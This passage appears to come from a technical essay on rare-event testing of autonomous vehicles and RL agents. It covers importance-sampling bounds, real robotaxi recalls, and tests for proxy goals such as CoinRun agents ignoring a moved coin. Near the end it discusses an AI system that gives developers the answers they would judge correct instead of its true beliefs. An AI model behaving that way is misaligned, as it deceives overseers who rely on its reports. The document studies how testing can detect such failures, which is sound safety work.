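Deep-PrAE treats unexplored inputs as failures. If every run in the first batch had a positive input, no safe run would have ruled out failures at negative values, so the method would count all negative values as failures and report a bound above 50%. A bound that high would immediately show the tester that something was missing. An ordinary proposal would give an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 here.

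On the problem with two normal inputs, the true rate always fell between the upper bound and a matching lower bound, even though the first batch came from the same cross-entropy method that had missed one of the two places. For the probability that a ten-step random walk crosses a threshold, the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

### The driving test and the monotonicity condition

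Arief and colleagues also applied Deep-PrAE to a car that follows a human-driven vehicle for 60 seconds. The lead driver changes acceleration at random every 4 seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs, and a run fails if the gap between the vehicles closes. The following car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. In the hardest version of the test, its braking is limited to 2 metres per second squared.

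Each method had 10,000 runs, and direct Monte Carlo produced no crashes. Single-normal cross-entropy and splitting gave stable estimates, but two methods with richer proposals gave higher ones. These were cross-entropy with 64 normal distributions and a method that used the Deep-PrAE proposal but ran the simulator on every draw. Arief and colleagues conclude that the stable estimates were too low. This is reasonable because missing a failure mode usually makes an estimate too low, but nobody has a reference value for this system.

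Using the boxes directly, without the neural network, left a jagged boundary with 5,644 dominating points instead of 42, and the relative error was three times as high.

Arief and colleagues report that Deep-PrAE could check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, at a relative error of about 1%, with 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds of computing. Direct Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. The 1% covers only the error in estimating the probability of the region the network marked, not how closely that region matches the real crash region. In the last step the network classifies each draw as a failure or not, so the tester can shrink the 1% as far as they like by taking more draws, without running another simulation.

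The guarantee also depends on monotonicity, which nobody has proved for this system. The evidence is a set of plots that vary two inputs and hold the other 13 fixed. In these plots, the crashes fill one side. Arief and colleagues themselves describe the driving task as close to monotone.

The assumption that more extreme inputs never make a run safer could plausibly fail. If the lead driver brakes harder early on, both vehicles are slower by the time the driver brakes again, and the later braking may no longer cause a crash.

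Other systems clearly violate the condition. The hovering drone in Lipkis and Agogino's test fails only in strips along the diagonals, so a larger error along one axis can move it from a failing position to a safe one. When the condition is false, the upper bound can be too low. Suppose a system with one input has some very rare failures and also fails whenever the input is between 2 and 2.1, which happens in 0.5% of runs. After a single safe run at 3, the method treats every input from 0 to 3 as safe, including this band, so the upper bound could be thousands of times too low.

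The boxes also become almost useless with many inputs. For two random runs with 15 independent inputs, the chance that a given one is milder in every input is 1 in 33,000. With the 404 driver weights that O'Kelly and colleagues used, the box from a safe run would contain practically no other runs. The network can mark as safe only what the boxes contain, so the bound would be close to 1.

### Would the variance explode?

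Uesato and colleagues argued that if the proposal built from their failure predictor had vastly undersampled any failure condition, the importance weights would have made the variance of their estimates explode. The actual variance would explode, but a tester would see this only if some of the undersampled failures turned up in the sample.

The table shows five sampling methods applied to the two-sided example, with 10,000 runs each. The last two columns describe tests that contain no failure below −3.5.

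| Runs drawn from | Chance of at least one failure below −3.5 | Typical estimate without one | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal centred at 4, standard deviation 1 | 3 in 10 billion | 3.2 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Normal centred at 4, standard deviation 2 | 59% | 3.2 in 100,000 | 3% |
| Normal centred at 4 for 90% of runs, operating distribution for 10% | 21% | 3.2 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Equal mixture of normals centred at 4 and −3.5 | practically 100% | – | – |
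| Operating distribution (direct Monte Carlo) | 90% | 0 | – |

With the wider proposal, Uesato and colleagues' argument holds most of the time. A failure on the low side has an average weight of about 2.6, enough to multiply the estimate by about nine and raise the reported relative error to roughly 90%, which a tester would notice. But 41% of tests contain no such failure, and their results look as reliable as any others. With the narrow proposal, testers never see this sign of a problem.

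Uesato and colleagues had better evidence for their estimates than the variance, because they also measured failure rates directly. They ran 5 million direct episodes for the driving agent and 20 million for the humanoid, and checked how often the predictor's estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured rates. This check would have exposed any missed mode that accounted for most of those agents' failures. Testers who need importance sampling because they cannot run enough direct episodes cannot repeat this check.

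They also acknowledge that if the predictor rates some dangerous conditions as too safe, the estimate will often be too low.

### Diagnostics and defences

The effective sample size is a common check on importance sampling. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it measures how many equally weighted runs the sample is equivalent to. In the two-sided example with the narrow proposal, the 5,000 or so failing runs have an effective sample size of about 1,800, which seems adequate but would be the same if the low-side failures didn't exist.

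Computing the effective sample size over all 10,000 runs, including the safe ones, doesn't help either. It comes to only about ten, because a few draws near zero carry most of the weight. The proposal gives the same result in the one-sided problem, where it works very well. Any proposal that concentrates on failures covers ordinary operation badly, so this check cannot distinguish a missed failure mode from a safe region that the proposal was right to skip.

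Starting the search from several places raises the chance of finding every mode. If each search ends in the common mode 90% of the time and in the other mode 10% of the time, five searches have a 59% chance of all missing the second mode, and 20 searches have a 12% chance. In practice nobody knows these percentages, and a search can settle on the same pattern of failure every time, as adaptive stress testing did in the truck tests.

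Wider proposals explore more of the input space. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* includes a problem with two inputs and three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. A light-tailed proposal failed to find that region during its learning rounds and gave a biased estimate. The paper's heavier-tailed proposal was more likely to find it but could still miss it.

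Mixing in runs from the operating distribution ensures that any failure that happens in use can turn up in the test. It also limits how large a weight can get. But a failure may still take many runs to appear. In the table, a tenth of the runs come from the operating distribution, and 79% of tests still contain no failure on the low side. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester needs about 129,000 runs in all, ten times as many as with direct Monte Carlo.

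### Finite-sample bounds

A limit on the weights makes it possible to prove an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do this for control systems. They train a Gaussian process to find where failures concentrate, and draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from that region and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure rate is no higher than

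$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the importance-sampling estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. This bound doesn't need monotonicity, and it holds however badly the Gaussian process has mapped the failures.

On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the Gaussian process missed some failures. From a million runs at $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from direct sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%. In a cruise-control test with a failure rate of 0.85%, the bound approached the true rate much faster than the bound from direct sampling did.

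Both failure rates are near 1%. The bound is much weaker for rarer failures because of the formula's last term, which is about $8.6\,W/N$ at 95% confidence regardless of what the runs found. Since $W$ is at least 1, the bound can never go below $8.6/N$, while direct Monte Carlo gives a bound of $3/N$ when it sees no failures.

In the two-sided example, with 10,000 runs and a tenth of them from the operating distribution, the term alone is 8.6 in 1,000. The bound is correct but 33 times the true rate. A direct test of 10,000 runs would typically produce two or three failures, and three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.8 in 1,000.

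Much of this looseness comes from the formula, and a sharper inequality would reduce it. But without an assumption about where failures can lie, any bound must depend mainly on the runs from the operating distribution, because the rest of the proposal produces almost none of the failures it wasn't built for. If the 1,000 such runs in the example contain no unexpected failures, the rule of three limits the rate of missed failures to 3 in 1,000, about 100 times the estimate for the known mode. Lowering that limit to the known mode's 3.2 in 100,000 would take about 94,000 such runs.

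## Failures the simulator cannot produce

A large enough sample from the operating distribution will include every kind of failure the simulator can produce. But if a failure depends on something the simulator doesn't vary, no sample will include it, and neither the estimate nor its standard error will show that it is missing.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all settings of the simulator parameters. The failure rate that a simulation measures is

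$$p_{\text{sim}} = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,p_0(x)\,dx.$$

Importance sampling, splitting, adaptive stress testing and learned predictors all choose among the settings in $\mathcal{X}$, and Deep-PrAE's upper bound covers only failures in $\mathcal{X}$. A real failure that no setting in $\mathcal{X}$ reproduces adds zero to the integral, whatever the proposal distribution or the number of runs.

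Failures the simulator cannot produce are a worse problem than a missed failure mode inside the parameter space. The proposal centred at 4 almost always missed the failures below −3.5, but its estimate was still right on average. When the simulator cannot produce a situation, no test includes it, so even an unbiased estimate of $p_{\text{sim}}$ is, on average, lower than the real failure rate.

### The inside and outside parts of the real rate

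Call a real situation "inside" if some parameter setting reproduces it and "outside" if none does. Let $\pi$ be the share of real situations that are outside, $p_{\text{in}}$ the failure rate in inside situations and $p_{\text{out}}$ the failure rate in outside ones. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}} + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose the simulation correctly finds that the system fails in 1 in 100 million of the situations the simulator can produce. Suppose also that the simulator cannot produce 1 in 10,000 real situations, and that the system fails in 1 in 100 of those. They then contribute 1 failure per million real situations, and the real failure rate is about 1.01 per million, roughly 100 times the simulated rate.

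With the same $\pi$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, the ratio depends on how rare the simulated failures are.

| Simulated rate, per million | Real rate, per million | Real rate ÷ simulated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

For a system that fails once in 10,000 runs, the outside part hardly matters. It matters most when the simulated rate is tiny, which is when testers need rare-event methods. In the third row, fixing every failure the simulator can produce would lower the real rate by only 1%. Suppose two versions of the system did equally well in outside situations but had simulated rates of 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Their real failure rates would differ by less than 1%, despite the tenfold difference in simulation.

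The simulated rate can still serve as a lower bound. Subtracting $p_{\text{in}}$ from both sides gives

$$p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{in}} = \pi\,(p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{in}}),$$

so the real rate is at least $p_{\text{in}}$ whenever the system fails at least as often outside the simulator's range as inside it. That is likely for most systems, because engineers have tuned them on the inside situations. Even if the system never failed in outside situations, $p_{\text{in}}$ would be too high by only 0.01% in this example.

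The lower bound also requires $p_{\text{in}}$ to be correct. The operating distribution must give the situations the simulator can produce their true probabilities, and the simulator must not cause crashes that wouldn't happen on the road. Norden and colleagues' simulator had no radar, which might have prevented some of the crashes they found in OpenPilot, so the rate they measured could be higher than the real one. Even a tight upper bound on the simulated rate does not give an upper bound on the real rate.

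### What the ACAS X simulator held fixed

Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who obey every advisory after a fixed delay. They also gave every aircraft the same collision-avoidance system and left all randomness out of how the aircraft respond to their controls, so once a pilot began to obey, the vertical speed followed the textbook response exactly.

No search of this simulator could find a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading, an aircraft without a collision-avoidance system, or a pilot who ignores an advisory or climbs too gently. The closest it came to a disobedient pilot was one who flew the wrong way in the seconds before starting to comply. Yet Lee and colleagues list surveillance noise and pilot response delay among the reasons near collisions can't be eliminated. They say later versions might treat sensors, aircraft motion and pilot response as random.

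These simplifications would distort a low failure rate proportionally more than a high one. Espindle and colleagues found that about 3 in 1,000 encounters in their US model led to a near collision without TCAS. If both pilots ignored their advisories in 1 encounter in 100, this would add roughly 3 near collisions per 100,000 encounters. That is about a sixth of the rate measured for ACAS X on the Lincoln Laboratory model, 17 per 100,000, but 30 times the rate of a system that fails in 1 in a million simulated encounters.

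### Road failures that tests may have missed

Recall filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe several failures of this kind. The companies don't say in these filings what their simulations had covered, so readers have to infer the missing parameter from how the car failed.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car predicted its movement wrongly and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) calls such combinations exceptionally rare.

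The missing parameter was probably the angle between a towed vehicle and the vehicle towing it. Traffic simulators usually move each vehicle roughly in the direction it points. In O'Kelly and colleagues' highway simulation, for example, every car starts within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead, and no setting produces a vehicle that travels at a fixed angle to its own heading. Both Waymo cars known to have encountered the pickup hit it, which suggests a very high $p_{\text{out}}$. However, a car that passed it safely would not appear in the filing.

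A related problem was already public. Waymo's competitor Cruise had updated its software in March 2023 because its cars could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*.

The best-known case is Cruise's crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software classified the impact as a sideways collision, and the car tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

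At least three things that a simulator might leave out contributed to this:

- A collision between two other road users changed where one of them was.
- The pedestrian was low on the ground and close to the car, where the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar sensors.
- The worst part happened after the first impact. O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator ends a run when two bodies touch, so it could have produced the crash but never the dragging.

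*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But Koopman also shows that part of the failure was ordinary late braking. The pedestrian entered the car's lane about 21 feet ahead, and the car would have avoided her entirely if it had braked then. It started braking about half a second later. A simulator that varied only the moment a pedestrian steps into the road could have revealed this delay.

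After the crash, Cruise spent three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating similar situations. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Simulation could help estimate the rate once Cruise knew what to simulate.

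### Newer cases

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software either failed to recognise the zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

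Test conditions often leave out temporary road works, though these are an obvious thing to simulate. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, define nominal conditions, the standard conditions a vehicle is designed for, as roads that have no temporary construction sites and where everyone obeys the traffic rules. Tests limited to these conditions exclude both the Phoenix closures and the driver who hit the pedestrian in San Francisco.

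AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The missing parameter may be how long the officer stays out of sight. Koopman describes the Cruise car as behaving as if it had forgotten a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. In both cases, the software lost information about something it could no longer see. A simulator that gives the software a complete list of nearby people and vehicles at every moment cannot produce either failure.

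Some surprising failures are within the simulator's range. In 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other vehicles will do. The situation was ordinary, and earlier software had handled it better. A simulator with school buses could have caught the change if the failure predicate counted driving past a bus with its red lights flashing.

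### Adding the missing parameter

Developers can add each missing quantity to the simulator once they know about it. The simulator can then produce more of the situations that occur in reality, so its estimate covers more of the real failure rate. This helps more when the situations it cannot produce are mostly of a few common kinds than when they are of many rare kinds.

Suppose the outside share $\pi$ of 1 in 10,000 consists of 1,000 kinds of situation, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. If engineers find ten of them in field data and add them to the simulator, $\pi$ falls by only 1%. If ten kinds made up 90% of $\pi$ instead, adding them would reduce it tenfold.

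The freeway closures suggest that even one familiar category contains many variants. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures, and in May cars entered closed lanes in a different way. It updated the software in June and resumed freeway service on the 25th. AutoSpies counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the company from its freeways, and on 19 November Waymo filed another recall, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The later incidents are weak evidence about Waymo's simulator, because the company may have simulated those situations and its software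 still handled them badly.

Each new parameter also needs a probability. Nobody has good data on how often tow trucks pull pickups with turned wheels, so the tester has to guess, and the guess directly affects the estimated failure rate. Adding parameters also makes importance weights harder to control.

Making the tests inside the simulator harder can't replace this work, because a car that handles extreme situations may still fail in milder ones it has never met. Li and colleagues tested whether eight open-source driving programs that passed a critical test would also pass less critical ones, and most did not do so reliably. Passing harder tests is even weaker evidence about situations the simulator cannot produce.

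### Driving in fewer situations

A company can narrow the conditions in which the car drives instead of widening the simulator. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, but slowed down instead of stopping. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the interim remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

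This reduces $\pi$ directly and doesn't require a realistic model of flood water. But it works only for situations that the company can identify and predict. For example, weather forecasts can warn of floods, but there is no similar warning for a pickup being towed at an angle.

### Generative simulators

The generative driving simulators of 2025 and 2026 appear to offer a more general solution. They use neural networks trained on recorded driving to generate new scenes from random numbers, and sometimes from a written description, instead of moving vehicles according to a list of parameters. The random numbers and the description become the simulator parameters. These simulators can produce many scenes that nobody wrote a parameter for.

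In principle, a model trained on recorded driving may give every conceivable scene some probability above zero, which would make $\pi$ zero. The estimate can still be wrong if some of those probabilities are far too low. Suppose a situation occurs once in 10 million real drives and the model generates it once in $10^{15}$ scenes. The simulated rate then includes only a hundred-millionth of that situation's true contribution, which is practically the same as leaving it out. This error is no easier to detect than a situation missing from the simulator's range. The model is also least reliable for situations that are rare or absent in the recordings.

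A tester can ask for a particular scene, such as a pedestrian lying under the car's front bumper, and run the system in many versions of it. If the generated scenes are realistic, the runs give the failure rate in that situation, but not how often the situation occurs. Someone also has to think to ask for the scene, and Cruise's staff had dismissed a very similar one as unrealistic.

### Known and unknown unsafe scenarios

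ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, addresses hazards in road vehicles that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It aims to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to show that the risk from the unknown hazardous ones, often called unknown unsafe scenarios, is acceptably low. The Cruise crash is a good example of the kind of hazard the standard covers. Koopman notes that the outside engineers who investigated it found no hardware or software fault.

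Whether a failure is known is separate from whether the simulator can produce it. Lee and colleagues knew about sensor noise, but their simulator could not produce it. Norden and colleagues' simulator could produce OpenPilot's crash in bright sun, but the crash was unknown until their tests found it. Rare-event methods are good at finding unknown failures that the simulator can produce, but they cannot find unknown failures outside its range. For example, they cannot find the failures of an agent with a proxy goal if the proxy diverges from the intended goal only in situations the simulator cannot produce.

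Engineers can use the standard's categories to sort the scenarios they have found, but not to work out how many unknown ones remain. A developer has to estimate that number from real driving.

### Estimating the unseen share from field data

Suppose a fleet records $N$ separate segments of real driving, someone sorts them into kinds of situation, and the simulator covers every kind seen so far. The outside share $\pi$ is then the chance that the next segment belongs to a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of this chance in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

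$$\hat\pi = \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why it works, let kind $k$ have probability $\pi_k$. It is missing from all $N$ segments with probability $(1-\pi_k)^N$, so the average total probability of the missing kinds is

$$\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)^N.$$

The average of $N_1/N$ is the same sum with the exponent $N-1$ instead of $N$, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction. If a million segments contain 100 kinds that appeared only once, the estimated outside share is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example.

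This gives $\pi$ but not $p_{\text{out}}$. The cautious choice is to set $p_{\text{out}} = 1$, which assumes that the system always fails in a new kind of situation. The rate of failures outside the simulator could then be as high as 1 in 10,000 segments, which is 10,000 times the simulated rate of 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, lowering this bound to 1 in 100 million would require the fleet to record about 300 million segments in a row without meeting anything new. Showing directly that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 million would take the same number of segments without a failure.

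A better approach is to rebuild the 100 one-off situations in the simulator and run the system in each, because they are the best available sample of the new kinds of situation still to come. If the system fails in one of the 100, the estimate of $p_{\text{out}}$ is 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 5%. The outside part is then about 1 in a million and probably below 5 in a million. That upper figure is still 500 times the simulated rate.

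Counting failures in the same million segments would give a similar bound, about 3 in a million if none occurred. But with rebuilt situations, human drivers can collect the recordings, so nobody has to expose the public to an untested system, and engineers can reuse the recordings for every new software version.

These calculations assume that segments are independent draws from the traffic the system will meet in future, but segments from the same fleet can easily be related. Two Waymo cars encountered the same pickup truck within minutes, and seven entered closed lanes on one day, so there are fewer independent observations than segments. Traffic also changes when a company expands, so a million segments from city streets give no bound on how often new situations arise on freeways.

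The result depends even more on how finely the tester sorts the recordings into kinds. If every small difference makes a new kind, almost every segment is new and $\hat\pi$ is close to 1. If the kinds are broad, the pickup in Phoenix counts as one more tow truck, which the fleet has seen thousands of times, and the estimated outside share doesn't change. A useful kind would group situations that the system handles in the same way, but the tester doesn't yet know how the system will handle a new situation.

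## Tests built around suspected proxy goals

After a crash, engineers can add the missing parameter to the simulator. An agent with a proxy goal may never crash, because it still avoids obstacles and finishes its runs, so a tester has to look for the wrong goal on purpose. The usual test has four steps:

1. Guess a proxy goal that would have earned the agent about as much reward in training as the intended goal.
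2. Find a separating parameter, meaning a simulator parameter with settings at which the two goals call for different behaviour.
3. Run the agent at those settings.
4. Count how often it does what each goal calls for.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise condition for step 2. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the average reward, under the intended goal, of behaviour $\pi$ when the simulator parameters have the values $\theta$. The setting $\theta$ separates the goals if some behaviour $\tilde\pi$ that is ideal for the proxy falls short by more than a chosen amount $C$:

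$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi;\theta) - V(\tilde\pi;\theta) > C.$$

This shortfall is the regret of $\tilde\pi$. If every behaviour that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, neither training nor testing in that setting provides evidence against the proxy.

Step 1 depends mostly on imagination. Di Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, for example because the proxies use simpler features or the agent can achieve them more often.

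### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level and runs past obstacles to a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents perform on unfamiliar levels. A program can generate any number of different levels, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, rewarding it with 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

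They then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents trained with random placement in only 2% of levels missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced misses further.

Counting missed coins understates how often an agent ignores them, because an agent on its way to the end sometimes hits the coin by accident. Di Langosco and colleagues measured these accidents by checking how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. If that happens in half of all levels, an agent that finishes without the coin in 45% of levels is ignoring it in about 90%. In their experiment, even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them.

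The agent's behavior fits "move right", but it also fits "reach the end wall". The agent's critic, the part of its network that predicts future reward, gave much higher predictions at the end of the level, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. That suggests the agent was heading for the wall. To separate the two proxies, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 runs that reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on how often the agent would stop there is about 2.6% of such runs. A tester who had used the critic to guess the proxy would therefore have picked the wrong one.

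### Mazes, keys and chests

Di Langosco and colleagues tried the same approach with three other proxies.

| Test | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Red line and yellow gem in random places | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
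| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The cheese maze experiments also varied the region of the top right corner where the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

The 89% comes from 102 runs, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. It excludes runs in which the only path to the gem crossed the red line. Whether going to the gem is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test in a simplified maze that was always 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends. Even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects in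 this maze before time runs out. The paper plots each agent's preference against its capability, because goal misgeneralization depends on how the two interact.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen. An agent like this can still open every chest, so a failure predicate has to count wasted time or keys.

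### From a suspected proxy to a failure rate

Once a tester suspects that the CoinRun agent just runs to the right, estimating how often this matters is an ordinary rare-event problem. Coin position becomes a simulator parameter, and "reached the end without the coin" becomes the failure predicate. If a share $\alpha$ of levels has a moved coin and the agent misses it in a share $r$ of those, the failure rate is

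$$p = \alpha\, r.$$

Levels with the coin at the end contribute nothing, since an agent that reaches the end there gets the coin.

If the coin is away from its usual place in 1 level in 100,000 and the agent misses it half the time, the failure rate is 5 per million. Direct Monte Carlo needs about 20 million runs to estimate this rate with a relative error of 10%. A proposal distribution that moves the coin in half the levels needs about 300 runs for the same error, with each failure given a weight of 1/50,000. Multilevel splitting could use the agent's closest distance to the coin as its score, and adaptive stress testing could search for the most likely coin position that leads to a miss.

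None of this could have worked on the original game, where coin position wasn't a parameter. The reward already recorded whether the agent got the coin, so someone could have written a predicate for runs that end with the agent at the far right and the coin uncollected, but no run could have satisfied it.

### When the separating parameter hardly ever varies

A test can reveal almost nothing about the proxy even if the simulator includes the separating parameter. If the coin is moved in 1 level in 100,000, a direct test of 10,000 levels has only a 10% chance of including such a level. An adaptive method doesn't necessarily do better. If the cross-entropy method starts with 5,000 levels drawn from the ordinary distribution, there is a 95% chance that none has a moved coin. The agent's closest distance to the coin is then zero in every run that reaches the end, so the score doesn't show that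 coin position matters. A tester who suspects the proxy can move the coin deliberately.

Rare separating levels also let an agent learn the proxy in the first place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that fails completely in a share $\alpha$ of levels loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, an agent that always pursues the proxy can count as fully trained. They prove that such an agent can exist, but not that training will produce it. A tester who looks only at average reward could also miss the problem, because with $\alpha$ at 1 in 1,000 this agent could score within 0.001 of the best possible average.

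Their experiments used three small grid worlds, where the share of training levels that separated the goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels followed the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of training in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. An agent can therefore keep a proxy goal that a modest test would expose. If 1% of levels separate the goals, 300 ordinary test levels have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1 in 100,000 do, the same chance requires 300,000 levels.

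The estimated failure rate is also proportional to $\alpha$. If the operating distribution comes from the same records as the training levels, it probably has the same narrow range. If coins were out of place in 1 real level in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, the failure rate in the example would be 0.5%, a thousand times the estimate.

### What a passed test rules out

An agent that passes doesn't follow the suspected proxy at the tested settings, but it could still have any other goal that calls for the same behaviour at all of those settings.

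Suppose a tester varies the coin's position and the level's length in a game like CoinRun but keeps the coin yellow. The agent collects the coin in all 10,000 runs. The table shows what an agent with each of three goals would do.

| Level | "Run to the right" | "Get the coin" | "Get whatever is yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow coin at the end, short level | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
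| Yellow coin in the middle, short level | Usually misses it | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Yellow coin in the middle, long level | Usually misses it | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Grey coin in the middle, yellow gem at the end | Usually misses it | Gets the coin | Usually misses it |

The tester ran levels like those in the first three rows, so the test rules out "run to the right" but cannot distinguish the other two goals. By the rule of three, the rate of missed coins is below 3 in 10,000, but only for levels with yellow coins. If 1 in 100 real levels looks like the last row, an agent that goes for yellow things could fail in nearly 1% of real levels, about 30 times that bound.

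The yellow-line maze was a real case of this. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that training varied the maze's layout and size (from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares), the position of the line and the background textures. An agent could pass any number of tests in such mazes and still have learned to look for yellow things, because the target was always both yellow and a line.

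Passing becomes even weaker evidence once a test is well known. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe the moved coin as one of the field's standard challenges and present an agent that solves it without new reward information from the changed levels. This improves on agents that need retraining. But a researcher who knows that the coin will move can keep adjusting a method until it passes, and passing that way gives no evidence about other proxies.

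Sometimes the tester can't check the behaviour that would separate two goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study an AI system that answers questions about things its developers can't observe. The developers reward answers they judge correct. An honest system reports what it believes, while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. Both earn full reward as long as the developers' judgements are right. The two systems differ only when the developers would be mistaken, and then the developers don't know which answer to reward.

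Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem concerns training, but a behavioural test has the same weakness if the developers judge the answers. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest system is, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the system or tests on questions whose answers someone other than the developers knows.

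### Letting an algorithm find the separating settings

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to remove the need for a guess. In their method, an adversary picks the training levels on which the agent has the highest regret. If the agent runs to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere, it earns nothing where it could have earned the full reward, so the adversary picks more levels of that kind. The method repeats these steps during training:

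1. Draw new levels from the training distribution and estimate the agent's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.
4. In the more advanced version, make small random changes to the stored levels and keep the results if their regret is high.

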